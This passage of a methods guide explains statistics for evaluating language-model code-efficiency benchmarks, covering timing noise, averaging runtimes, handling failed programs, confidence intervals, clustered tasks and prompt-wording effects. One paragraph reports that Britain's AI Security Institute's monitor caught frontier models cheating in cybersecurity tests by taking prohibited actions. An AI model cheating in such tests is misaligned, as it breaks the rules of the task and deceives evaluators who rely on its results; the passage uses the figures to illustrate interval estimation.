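Early stopping also exaggerates real differences. With ten executions per program and a CV of 5%, only differences of about 4.7% or more are significant. If one program is really 1% faster, a researcher who stops there because the result is significant will report a difference nearly five times too large, and occasionally one in the wrong direction. Researchers who want to check the results along the way can plan the number of tests and use a stricter significance threshold for each. For five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 1.6%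 keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at 5%.

A comparison can also end without a winner. Melis's decision rule selects a program only if the data show, with the required confidence, that it is no slower than any other, and otherwise selects none.

### Faster reference programs that weren't measurably faster

Some benchmarks for code efficiency provide two solutions to each task, a baseline and a reference program that is supposed to be faster. Le and colleagues tested whether the reference programs are faster. They ran both solutions to 1,538 tasks from four Python benchmarks 30 times with each benchmark's test inputs, one task at a time on an otherwise idle desktop computer. They then compared the running times with a one-sided Mann-Whitney test at the 5% level.

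| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs in the original paper | Origin of the reference programs | Significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56 (5.6%) |
| Enamel | 164 | 6 | Human optimization | 11 (6.7%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 5 | Human optimization | 16 (13.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | 1 | Fast past submissions to LeetCode | 11 (4.3%) |
| All | 1,538 | | | 94 (6.11%) |

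Le and colleagues did not correct for the number of significance tests. If every reference program had been as fast as its baseline, about 77 of the 1,538 would still have counted as significantly faster by chance. Most of the 94 significant results are probably real, because 92 had large effects, and chance differences in samples of 30 are nearly always smaller. Oddly, only two had small or medium effects, when chance alone should have produced about 70. Many reference programs were therefore probably slower than the baseline or didn't run properly. Le and colleagues count a program that fails tests or runs out of time as not significantly faster, so the remaining 94% includes those programs too.

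Noise in the original timings explains only part of the result. It can lead to the wrong choice of reference program when programs are chosen by measured runtime, as Mercury's were. One of Mercury's reference programs only reorders some conditions, and 30 runs showed no significant difference between it and the baseline. But EffiBench's reference programs, which make up nearly two-thirds of the total, are simply what GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote.

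To find other causes, two of the researchers compared the pairs of programs for 308 of the 1,444 tasks without a significant speedup. They found no meaningful change in 99 pairs. Fifteen of these were identical, and most of the others differed only in details such as variable names. The count of 99 may be slightly too high, because it includes four programs that replaced a handwritten loop or library call with a built-in function. Built-in functions are often much faster in Python, even if the number of steps grows with the input at the same rate.

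The other 209 reference programs had a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were too small for it to matter. For one Enamel task, the baseline checks every combination of three numbers in a list, and the reference program avoids this. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, which gives only 20 combinations.

When little of a program's running time depends on the algorithm, using a larger input is a more efficient way to detect a speedup than adding executions. Suppose a program takes 5 milliseconds, of which only 0.05 milliseconds depend on the algorithm. An algorithm that is twice as fast saves 0.5% of the total, and detecting that with a CV of 5% would take about 1,570 executions per program. If the input is large enough that the algorithm itself takes 5 milliseconds, the saving is about 25% and a handful of executions is enough.

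Le and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o write ten more demanding tests per task, then diagnose and repair the tests that failed. With 30 runs on the new tests, 94 of the 209 improved programs were significantly faster on DeepSeek's tests and 102 on GPT-4o's. Adding the 1,136 tasks that the researchers had not inspected by hand brought the totals to 323 and 342 of 1,345, or about a quarter.

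More than half of the 209 programs still showed no significant speedup. In some cases the new tests were faulty, for example because they called a helper function that the reference program doesn't have. In others the supposedly improved program may not be faster. Among the 209, the new tests revealed a speedup in about 70% of the human-optimized programs from Enamel and EvalPerf, but in only 37% to 46% of those that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for EffiBench. The prompt asked for inputs that make inefficient code run longer, so a significant result means that a program is faster on demanding inputs, not necessarily on typical ones.

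The choice of tests also changed how far apart the models appeared. Le and colleagues compared programs written by three newer models with the baselines and counted the tasks on which each model's program was significantly faster.

| Model | Original tests | DeepSeek's tests | GPT-4o's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 (9.8%) | 680 (44.2%) | 698 (45.4%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 (6.2%) | 396 (25.7%) | 402 (26.1%) |
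| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 (5.2%) | 274 (17.8%) | 262 (17.0%) |

The order of the models stayed the same, but the gap between the best and the worst grew from 5 percentage points to 26–28. All three columns use 30 runs per program, so the larger gap comes from the inputs.

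## From many runs to one number per cell

Each runtime in the running example's table summarizes 1,500 executions as one average. The type of average and the treatment of failed programs can both change which model looks fastest. An interval around the result also has to account for the small number of tasks and how closely related they are.

### Averages of times and ratios

An ordinary average of runtimes gives the slowest tasks most of the weight. Suppose nine tasks take 10 milliseconds each and a tenth takes 1,000, for an average of 109 milliseconds. Halving the runtime of all nine short tasks lowers the average by 4%, while cutting the long task's runtime by 10% lowers it by 9%.

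In Ashraf and colleagues' study, Phi-3-Mini's zero-shot programs were on average 9% faster than the human solutions. If the runtimes are in seconds, the difference totals 0.08 seconds over all 150 tasks, so a single slow human solution could account for all of it.

The same problem affects larger gaps. Le and colleagues cite Islam and colleagues' finding that human solutions to 298 LeetCode tasks took 74 milliseconds on average and GPT-4 Turbo's took 148. Over all 298 tasks, the difference adds up to 22 seconds, so one program that ran 22 seconds too long would be enough to produce it, even if GPT-4 Turbo's programs were typically as fast as the human ones.

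Researchers can give every task equal weight by dividing each runtime by that of a baseline program and averaging the ratios. The result then depends on which program is the baseline, as this example with two programs and two tasks shows.

| | X | Y | X / Y | Y / X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 s | 2 s | 0.5 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 100 s | 50 s | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary average | 50.5 s | 26 s | 1.25 | 1.25 |
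| Geometric mean | 10 s | 10 s | 1 | 1 |

With Y as the baseline, X is on average 25% slower. With X as the baseline, Y is on average 25% slower.

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. To calculate it, one can average their logarithms and exponentiate the result. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, recommended it for summarizing ratios like these. The geometric mean of X/Y is the reciprocal of that of Y/X, so the choice of baseline no longer matters.

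The main objection to the geometric mean is that it doesn't measure total time. X needs 101 seconds for the two tasks and Y needs 52, so someone who has to run both tasks equally often should choose Y. X and Y have the same geometric mean because halving a one-second runtime counts as much as halving a 100-second one.

Total time is the better measure if the benchmark resembles the work that people will run. LeetCode exercises do not, since the size of the test inputs largely determines how long each one takes. The geometric mean suits them better because it estimates a typical percentage difference, but it gives programs that finish in microseconds as much weight as any others, even if their measured times are mostly startup and noise.

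### Programs that fail

A program that crashes or gives the wrong answer can be very fast, so efficiency benchmarks usually time only programs that pass all the tests, as Le and colleagues describe. But if each model's average covers only the tasks it solved, a model that solves hard tasks looks slow.

Suppose model A solves eight easy tasks in 10 milliseconds each and two hard ones in 500 milliseconds each. Model B solves only the eight easy tasks, at the same speed. A does at least as well as B on every task, but its average time on solved tasks is 108 milliseconds and B's is 10. The table shows the results of applying common remedies to this example.

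| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over each model's own solved tasks | 108 ms | 10 ms |
| Average over tasks that both solve | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Failures count as 1 second | 108 ms | 208 ms |
| Failures count as 10 seconds | 108 ms | 2,008 ms |
| Capped speed score, human needs 10 ms for every task | 80.4% | 80% |
| Capped speed score, human is as fast as A | 100% | 80% |

Solovyeva and colleagues compare energy use only on problems that all their models solved, and report the share of correct solutions separately. This compares the models on the same problems but discards the hard ones. Islam and colleagues compare 20 models on the 298 tasks that all of them solved, about a third of the 878 in the study. The set also depends on the weakest model. Adding a 21st model that fails many tasks would change the comparison between the other 20, even though their programs stayed the same.

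Recording each failure as the time limit keeps every task in the comparison, but the limit is arbitrary and can determine the result. The median doesn't depend on the limit as long as failures count as slower than any success and fewer than half the programs fail. In the example, the median is 10 milliseconds for both models, so it doesn't reflect A's extra solutions.

Joint measures combine correctness and speed in one score. Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFFIBENCH-X*, a benchmark of 623 contest problems in six programming languages, score each program as

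human runtime / program runtime, capped at 1,

and give a program zero if it fails a test, crashes or runs out of time. A model's score is the average over all tasks. The cap prevents a few extremely fast programs from dominating the average.

The best model scored about 62%, which Qing and colleagues describe as 62% of human efficiency. But a model could get this score either by solving every task at 62% of the human speed or by solving 62% of the tasks at full human speed and failing the rest. These two models would be useful for very different things. The human baseline is also demanding, because it is the fastest available solution to each problem, not a typical one.

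The cap also introduces a small bias. If a model returned the human solution unchanged, timing noise would push some ratios below 1 and others above it, but only those below would affect the score. With single timings that vary by 5%, the model would score about 97% instead of 100%.

Since each remedy discards something, the safest choice is to report the pass rate over all tasks next to the runtime on the tasks that all models solved. Ashraf and colleagues report no pass rates. If Qwen2.5-Coder failed as often as it did in their earlier study, nearly a third of the programs included in its energy averages don't solve the problem.

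### Intervals for a pass rate

Few benchmark papers analyze their uncertainty at all. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test. Among researchers who do report intervals for pass rates, the most common choice is the normal interval. If a model passes a share p of N tasks, this interval is

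p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. With few tasks, it can give absurd results. If a model passes all 20 tasks, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

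The cause is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate, which may be far from the true one. An interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 solves this by including every true pass rate q that could plausibly have produced the observed result, meaning every q for which p and q differ by at most

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/N).

Solving for q, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

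[p + z²/(2N) ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value, which is called coverage. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks. With 100 tasks, normal intervals with a stated level of 95% had 92.5% coverage, and with fewer tasks they did worse. Wilson intervals came close to the stated level at every size.

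Bayesian intervals did too. They start from a prior, which is an assumption about which pass rates are likely before seeing any data, and update it with the results. If every pass rate is equally likely at first, the pass rate follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution after S passes and F failures. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, which for 20 passes out of 20 is 84% to 99.9%.

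This test favors the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true pass rates from the distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. They also tried mismatched priors and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. The Wilson interval makes no assumption about likely pass rates, so its good coverage is more informative.

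In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more methods while developing evalstats, a free software package that selects an interval to suit the data. The simulations used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Arawjo also drew small random samples from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true value. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals.

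| Tasks | Normal, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Normal, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The normal interval looks worse in the simulations because seven of the 12 pass rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, where samples often contain only failures or only passes. The normal interval's coverage was 17% in the worst simulated case, while the Wilson interval's never fell below 91%.

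For pass rates nearer the middle, the choice of method matters less. In the earlier study, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote 106 correct programs out of 150, which gives a normal interval of 63% to 78% and a Wilson interval of 63% to 77%. But the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the normal one at any sample size.

The Wilson interval needs a single pass or fail for each task. With five generations per task, each task instead has a score such as 0.6, and researchers can build an interval from these scores. A standard interval based on the t-distribution had 88% coverage in Arawjo's simulations with 15 tasks. Arawjo recommends first transforming the scores so that the interval can't extend below 0 or above 1, which raised coverage to 95%. With fewer than 15 tasks, evalstats reports no statistics.

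### Comparing two models on the same tasks

To compare two models, researchers need an interval for the difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison whenever both models attempted the same tasks. If d is the difference between their scores on one task, the standard error of the average difference is

√(variance of d across tasks / number of tasks).

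An equivalent formula uses the two models' separate standard errors and the correlation r between their scores:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Readers who have only the separate standard errors must assume that r is zero, which usually makes the interval too wide. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) Miller therefore encourages researchers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations along with the scores.

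For runtimes, d can be the logarithm of the ratio between the two programs' times, so that the average of d corresponds to the geometric mean of the ratios. Suppose one model's programs take 5% less time than another's by this measure, and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks. With 20 tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.83 to 1.09, so either model could be faster. With 150 tasks, it runs from 0.91 to just under 1. These intervals include the timing noise within each program.

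When there are few tasks, the paired formula can overstate the evidence for a difference in pass rates. Suppose models A and B attempt 20 tasks and get the same result on 16, while A alone solves the other four. A's pass rate is 20 percentage points higher, and the formula gives a 95% interval from 2 to 38 points, so the difference appears significant. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all four would favor the same model 12.5% of the time.

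Arawjo recommends an interval from Bonett and Price for this case. Their method adds one imaginary task that only A solves and one that only B solves, then applies nearly the same formula. In the example, the interval runs from −2 to 39 points, which no longer rules out a tie.

Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend a Bayesian method for paired results. In Arawjo's simulations, average coverage was 98% for Bonett and Price's interval and 97% for the Bayesian method. Bonett and Price's interval had slightly better worst-case coverage, at 92% against 89%, and is much faster to compute. Both methods are much better than the plain formula when models disagree on only a few tasks.

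### Tasks that belong together

The methods so far assume that tasks are independent. But many benchmarks contain clusters of related tasks, such as several questions about one text or several bugs in one program. A model that fails one task in a cluster is more likely to fail the others, so ten related tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such benchmarks. The calculation starts with each task's deviation from the model's average score, and adds up the deviations within each cluster. The standard error is then

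√(sum of the squared cluster totals) / number of tasks.

Positive and negative deviations partly cancel if the tasks in a cluster are unrelated, but they add up and increase the standard error if a model tends to pass or fail the tasks together. Suppose four tasks form two pairs, and a model passes both tasks in one pair and fails both in the other. The formula gives a standard error of 35 percentage points, the same as for two independent tasks. If each task were its own cluster, it would give 25. To compare two models, researchers can apply the same formula to the differences between the models' scores.

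The effect varies widely between benchmarks. Miller measured it for Anthropic's models on three of them. On DROP, which has many questions about each text, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which contains each math problem in ten languages, it was nearly twice as large. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 10% larger.

Repeated generations for one task also form a cluster, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, treats them this way. Miller found a threefold increase in the standard error when accounting for related questions, but the *evalci* paper cites Miller for the claim that accounting for repeated answers can more than triple it. The effect of repeated answers depends on how many there are and how much they vary.

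The size of the error can be predicted from the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. If every cluster contains m tasks, ignoring the clusters makes the standard error too small by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many versions of school math problems from templates. A small math model attempted each problem 64 times. For each simulated evaluation, Qiu selected 100 problems, either from 100 different templates or from fewer templates with several versions of each, and used 16 of the attempts at each problem. Qiu then checked how often 95% intervals contained the score for the full set.

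| Selection of 100 problems | Typical error of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 version each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 versions each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 versions each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 versions each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The intraclass correlation was 0.74. With ten versions per template, the formula gives a factor of 2.8, so the 100 problems carried only about as much information as 13 independent ones. The ordinary intervals were about as wide for ten templates as for 100, so a reader could not have told from them that the problems were not independent.

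The last column shows that methods for clustered data also fail when there are few clusters. Qiu also selected sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. When the tasks came from two repositories, intervals from resampling whole repositories had 53% coverage. With only one repository, there is nothing to resample, and coverage was zero. Ordinary intervals, which ignore the clusters, still had 83% coverage in that case.

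Qiu solves this by estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the factor above. For SWE-bench, the published results of ten other systems were enough, and coverage rose to 94–95%. Researchers without such results could fit a mixed model, which describes the variation between and within clusters with a few parameters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a mixed model pools all clusters into one estimate, while Miller's formula allows some clusters to be more redundant than others. With only two clusters, neither method gives a good estimate of the variation between them.

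Clusters are probably a minor issue in the running example, because 150 problems drawn at random from the thousands on LeetCode should include few close variants. They matter more in tests that run a few scenarios many times. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to review each run in cybersecurity tests for cheating, such as taking an action that the rules prohibit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) for GPT-5.4 and a rate of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

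If the 475 runs were independent, the Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 would run from 11% to 18%. But cheating may be easy in some scenarios and nearly impossible in others. If there were 25 scenarios with 19 runs each and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 2.5 times as large, and the interval would run from about 6% to 22%. This wider interval would be for the cheating rate across scenarios of this kind. For the rate on the same scenarios alone, the narrower interval is roughly right or slightly too wide, and more runs would narrow it further.

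### Resampling by task

Formulas for standard errors exist mainly for simple averages. For other summaries, such as a ratio of total runtimes or a median, researchers can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, describes the paired version for comparing two systems:

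1. Calculate the difference between the systems on all N tasks.
2. Draw N tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference between the systems on the tasks drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 1,000 and 5,000 times.
5. Use the spread of these differences to build the interval, for example by taking the range that contains the middle 95%.

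When a study has repeated runs, resampling must keep all of a task's data together. If a task is drawn twice, every generation and execution for that task counts twice, for both models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to a test that asks each question in several paraphrases. It resamples whole questions and keeps their paraphrases together. Resampling the 1,500 executions in the running example individually would repeat the pseudoreplication described earlier.

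Drawing new generations within each task while keeping the set of tasks fixed gives an interval for performance on those tasks only. This method requires several generations per task. Researchers don't always make clear which method they used for their published error bars. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which specifies neither the quantity shown nor the confidence level. If it means that the tasks stayed fixed, the bars don't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

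Bestgen argued in 2022 for using bootstrap intervals as widely as possible when comparing language systems. Later simulations support this only for larger test sets. If a model passes all 20 of 20 tasks, every bootstrap sample also contains 20 passes, so the interval has zero width, as does the interval from the normal approximation. In Arawjo's simulations, 95% bootstrap intervals for a pass rate had 69% coverage with 15 tasks and 91% with 100. For differences between two models' pass rates, coverage was 63% and 89%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap performed poorly on small sets, and Arawjo strongly advises against it for fewer than 100 tasks.

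The 150 tasks in the running example are enough for a bootstrap interval around a geometric mean, unless a few tasks have extreme ratios. The interval is less reliable for a ratio of total runtimes. If one task accounts for most of the total, about 37% of the bootstrap samples will omit it and 26% will include it more than once, so the ratio will vary widely between samples. The interval will be very wide, and it may still be too narrow, because resampling can't show the effect of including another task that slow.

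## What four models and four prompts can show

An interval calculated from 150 tasks shows how much a result might change with other tasks, but not with another prompt wording or another model. Ashraf and colleagues used one template for each of their four prompting strategies and tested each template on four models, but they draw conclusions about the strategies themselves.

### Fixed and random factors

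A factor is anything that varies in an experiment, such as the task, the prompt or the model. It is fixed if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about the values tested, and random if those values stand for a larger set. Prompts are a fixed factor for a company choosing between two templates it already uses, but a random factor for someone who wants to know whether chain-of-thought prompting saves energy. The more general question needs a wider interval, as it does for tasks.

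The psychologist Herbert Clark made this distinction famous in 1973 with *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Psychologists often showed people a few nouns and a few verbs, found a difference that was consistent across people, and drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. But if the nouns happened to be more familiar than the verbs, nearly everyone would respond faster to them, and testing more people would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases, standard tests could produce false alarms at least ten times as often as intended.

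*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) found the same problem in 63 of 100 brain-imaging experiments. It compares two possible titles for a paper, one about the brain's response to six specific words and one about its response to nouns and verbs. Researchers prefer the second, but their statistics usually support only the first. In simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, accounting for that variation reduced the standardized effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

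In a benchmark study, tasks correspond to an experiment's participants, and prompt wordings to the words used as stimuli. Westfall and colleagues counted only experiments with more stimuli than categories, because otherwise the effect of a stimulus can't be separated from the effect of its category. The running example would not have qualified, because it has 150 tasks but only one wording for each of its four strategies.

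### From one template to a strategy

In the running example, one chain-of-thought template gave the lowest average energy for two of four models. Concluding from this that chain-of-thought prompting yields efficient code requires several assumptions:

- The energy differences are larger than the noise.
- The chain-of-thought condition differed from the others only in its use of chain-of-thought.
- The template is typical of chain-of-thought templates.
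- Most other models would respond like the two that improved.
- Improving a human solution is a fair test of writing code.

Without a measure of spread, nobody can check the assumption about noise. There are specific reasons to doubt the others.

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this study, GPT-5 did the reasoning, and the small model only had to apply GPT-5's strategy and return code. Any saving could therefore come from GPT-5's advice instead of the prompting style. Adding a condition in which the small model writes its own strategy first would separate these two effects. Comparing that condition with the zero-shot prompt would show the effect of reasoning, and comparing it with the existing condition would show the value of GPT-5's help.

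The zero-shot and role prompts may hardly differ. Both contain a request for energy-efficient code with lower time and space complexity, and the main difference is the sentence about the senior engineer. Qwen2.5-Coder's identical memory averages already suggested that it wrote mostly the same code under both. The same is probably true of CodeLlama and StableCode, whose averages under the two prompts differ by less than 0.2 KiB out of about 640 in every difficulty category. The study therefore has closer to three treatments than four. Ashraf and colleagues emphasize that Qwen2.5-Coder beat the human baseline under all four strategies, but two of those results are probably repeated measurements of much the same code.

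Copying may also confound the comparison between prompts. The models sometimes returned several solutions or repeated the human one, and Ashraf and colleagues kept the first valid solution. If the solution they kept was sometimes the human code, the differences between prompts partly reflect how often each prompt led to a copy.

Rekhi and colleagues provide evidence on whether one template can represent a strategy. They first tested 21 prompts on three models, then took the eight that saved the most energy and tested them on ten models. Six of the 21 used only chain-of-thought. Some asked the model to reason explicitly, one had it write a strategy and then apply it, and one just asked for a more energy-efficient version in a second message. Of these six, only the second-message prompt reached the final eight, although two other finalists combined the same second message with other techniques.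 In Python, the second-message prompt alone cut energy use by 37% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and raised it by 74% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The role prompt that they adapted from Ashraf and colleagues reduced energy use by 44% across three models and 59 problems in the first stage, but by only 9% across ten models and 537 problems in the second. Part of the decline may be because they selected the prompts that did best in the first stage. These prompts asked for a new solution to a described problem, whereas Ashraf and colleagues asked for improvements to a popular human solution, so the two studies don't test quite the same skill.

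### Why more tasks can't replace more wordings

Suppose a researcher compares two strategies, with V wordings of each and N tasks, and collects one program per task and strategy. The variance of the estimated difference is approximately

2 × between-wording variance / V + variance of the per-task differences / N.

Adding tasks shrinks only the second term, and adding executions shrinks only part of that term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a fuller formula with the same property. With one wording per strategy, the first term stays at its maximum. It also can't be estimated, because the data contain no second wording of any strategy for comparison.

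The table below shows an invented example in which two strategies are equally good on average. The standard deviation is 2% across wordings of the same strategy and 12% across the per-task differences. The last column shows how often a standard test on those differences would still give a significant result.

| Wordings per strategy | Tasks | Standard error of the difference | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
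| 1 | 150 | 3.0% | 52% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.8% | 83% |
| 5, with 30 tasks each | 150 | 1.6% | 22% |
| 10, with 15 tasks each | 150 | 1.3% | 14% |
| 150, with 1 task each | 150 | 1.0% | 5% |

Using ten times as many tasks barely improves the estimate. It also makes false alarms more common, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the difference between two particular wordings. Messing also found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. In the last row, every task has its own wording, so the ordinary test already accounts for the variation between wordings. Westfall and colleagues make the same point about experiments in which every participant sees different stimuli.

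### Four models are four cases

The 600 programs each model wrote in the running example are evidence about that model, but a claim about small models in general rests on four cases. Two of the four saved energy with chain-of-thought. If the four were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of models that do would be 15% to 85%. Even a unanimous result would be weak evidence, because all four would agree one time in eight if chain-of-thought were equally likely to help or hurt each model.

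In the published averages, chain-of-thought used less energy than the zero-shot prompt for two models and more for the other two. The differences were −0.0024 mWh for StableCode, −0.0003 for Qwen2.5-Coder, +0.0007 for CodeLlama and +0.0018 for Phi-3-Mini, with a mean of −0.00005 mWh. If we treat the four models as a random sample, the interval for the mean is about −0.003 to +0.003 mWh, which contains all four differences.

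In a model-by-prompt interaction, a prompt's effect depends on the model. Of the variation among the 16 energy averages in the table, 49% is between models, 12% is between prompts, and the remaining 39% comes from interaction and noise. Interaction and noise of that size would alone produce differences between the four prompt averages about as large as those observed, so the data give no sign that any prompt is better across models.

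Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the success of prompting depends on the model, which is a claim about interaction. They could test it with their 150 per-task results by taking StableCode's change from zero-shot to chain-of-thought on each task and subtracting Phi-3-Mini's. These differences average −0.0042 mWh, and the standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √150. If the average is several standard errors from zero, the two templates affect these two models differently on tasks of this kind.

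Researchers disagree about whether to treat models as fixed or random. Messing treats them as fixed, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* allows either choice, depending on the claim. In its simulated example, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. With so few models, treating them as fixed is usually the only practical choice, and the conclusions then have to name the models.

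Treating language models as random also requires the right statistical model. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) looks for prompts that work well for recommendation tasks regardless of the language model. Its analysis gives each language model its own average performance but assumes a prompt has the same effect on all of them. If the effects differ between models, the error margins for the prompts will probably be too narrow.

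### How much wording matters in practice

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites an older result that formatting choices alone can change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Effects measured more recently are mostly much smaller, and they depend on what the researchers change and how they score the answers.

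Some studies alter the questions themselves. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, extra characters, irrelevant context and paraphrases to common benchmarks. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. As in Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues' study, a ranking counts as altered even if only two models trade places. For the mildest changes to the questions, the average rank correlation was about 0.9, which is what two swaps between neighboring models would produce.

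Romanou and colleagues found that on six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average for seven of eight models, and by 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The worst typo or spacing change lowered it by 6 to 9 points. They suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may also make questions easier by standardizing them. They attribute up to half of the variation in a model's results to such changes, but they ran each version once, so that share includes chance variation between runs and is an upper limit.

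In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words lowered models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by an average of 7.7 points, and changing sentence structure lowered them by 1.6. The models' ranking stayed highly stable. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that paraphrasing questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. A comparison of models can therefore remain valid after rewording even if their scores change.

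Other studies keep the question the same but reword the instructions, which is closer to the choice of template in the running example. Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU across four prompts. But in *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to imagine an alien creature and scores its novelty, one model's average ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six similar wordings. Each of these averages comes from only ten responses, so part of the range is due to chance.

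The effect of prompt wording can also depend on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase et al., 2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variation in the originality of ideas but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas. A study of correctness therefore can't establish how much wording affects energy use.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks. One common method scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy fell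 from 28 points to 0.5. The average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Scoring doesn't explain everything. On GPQA, a harder science test, the correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50 with the language-model judge. Human graders also found that changing the template affected whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions they checked.

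Language-model judges are also sensitive to wording. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judge models five versions of the same grading instructions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the same instructions were repeated. When the instructions for judging correctness were reworded, it averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 to 0.85 across judges. Hua and colleagues used one judging prompt per benchmark, so they show that rankings are stable under a fixed judge, but another judging prompt might have given different scores.

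Code benchmarks avoid much of this problem because tests check what a program does, regardless of how the model phrases its answer. Mathematics problems in Hua and colleagues' study had a similar advantage because software could check whether two expressions were equal. Rankings there had an average correlation of 0.96 with either scoring method. However, *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typos, synonyms and paraphrases can change the code a model writes. It compared the programs' structure, not their speed or energy use, so the size of the effect on those measures remains unknown.

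### Designs for a small budget

A study can test several wordings without generating more programs. Ashraf and colleagues could have written five templates per strategy and randomly assigned 30 of the 150 tasks to each. All four models would have received the same template for the same task, so comparisons between models would have stayed paired. The study would still have produced 2,400 programs.

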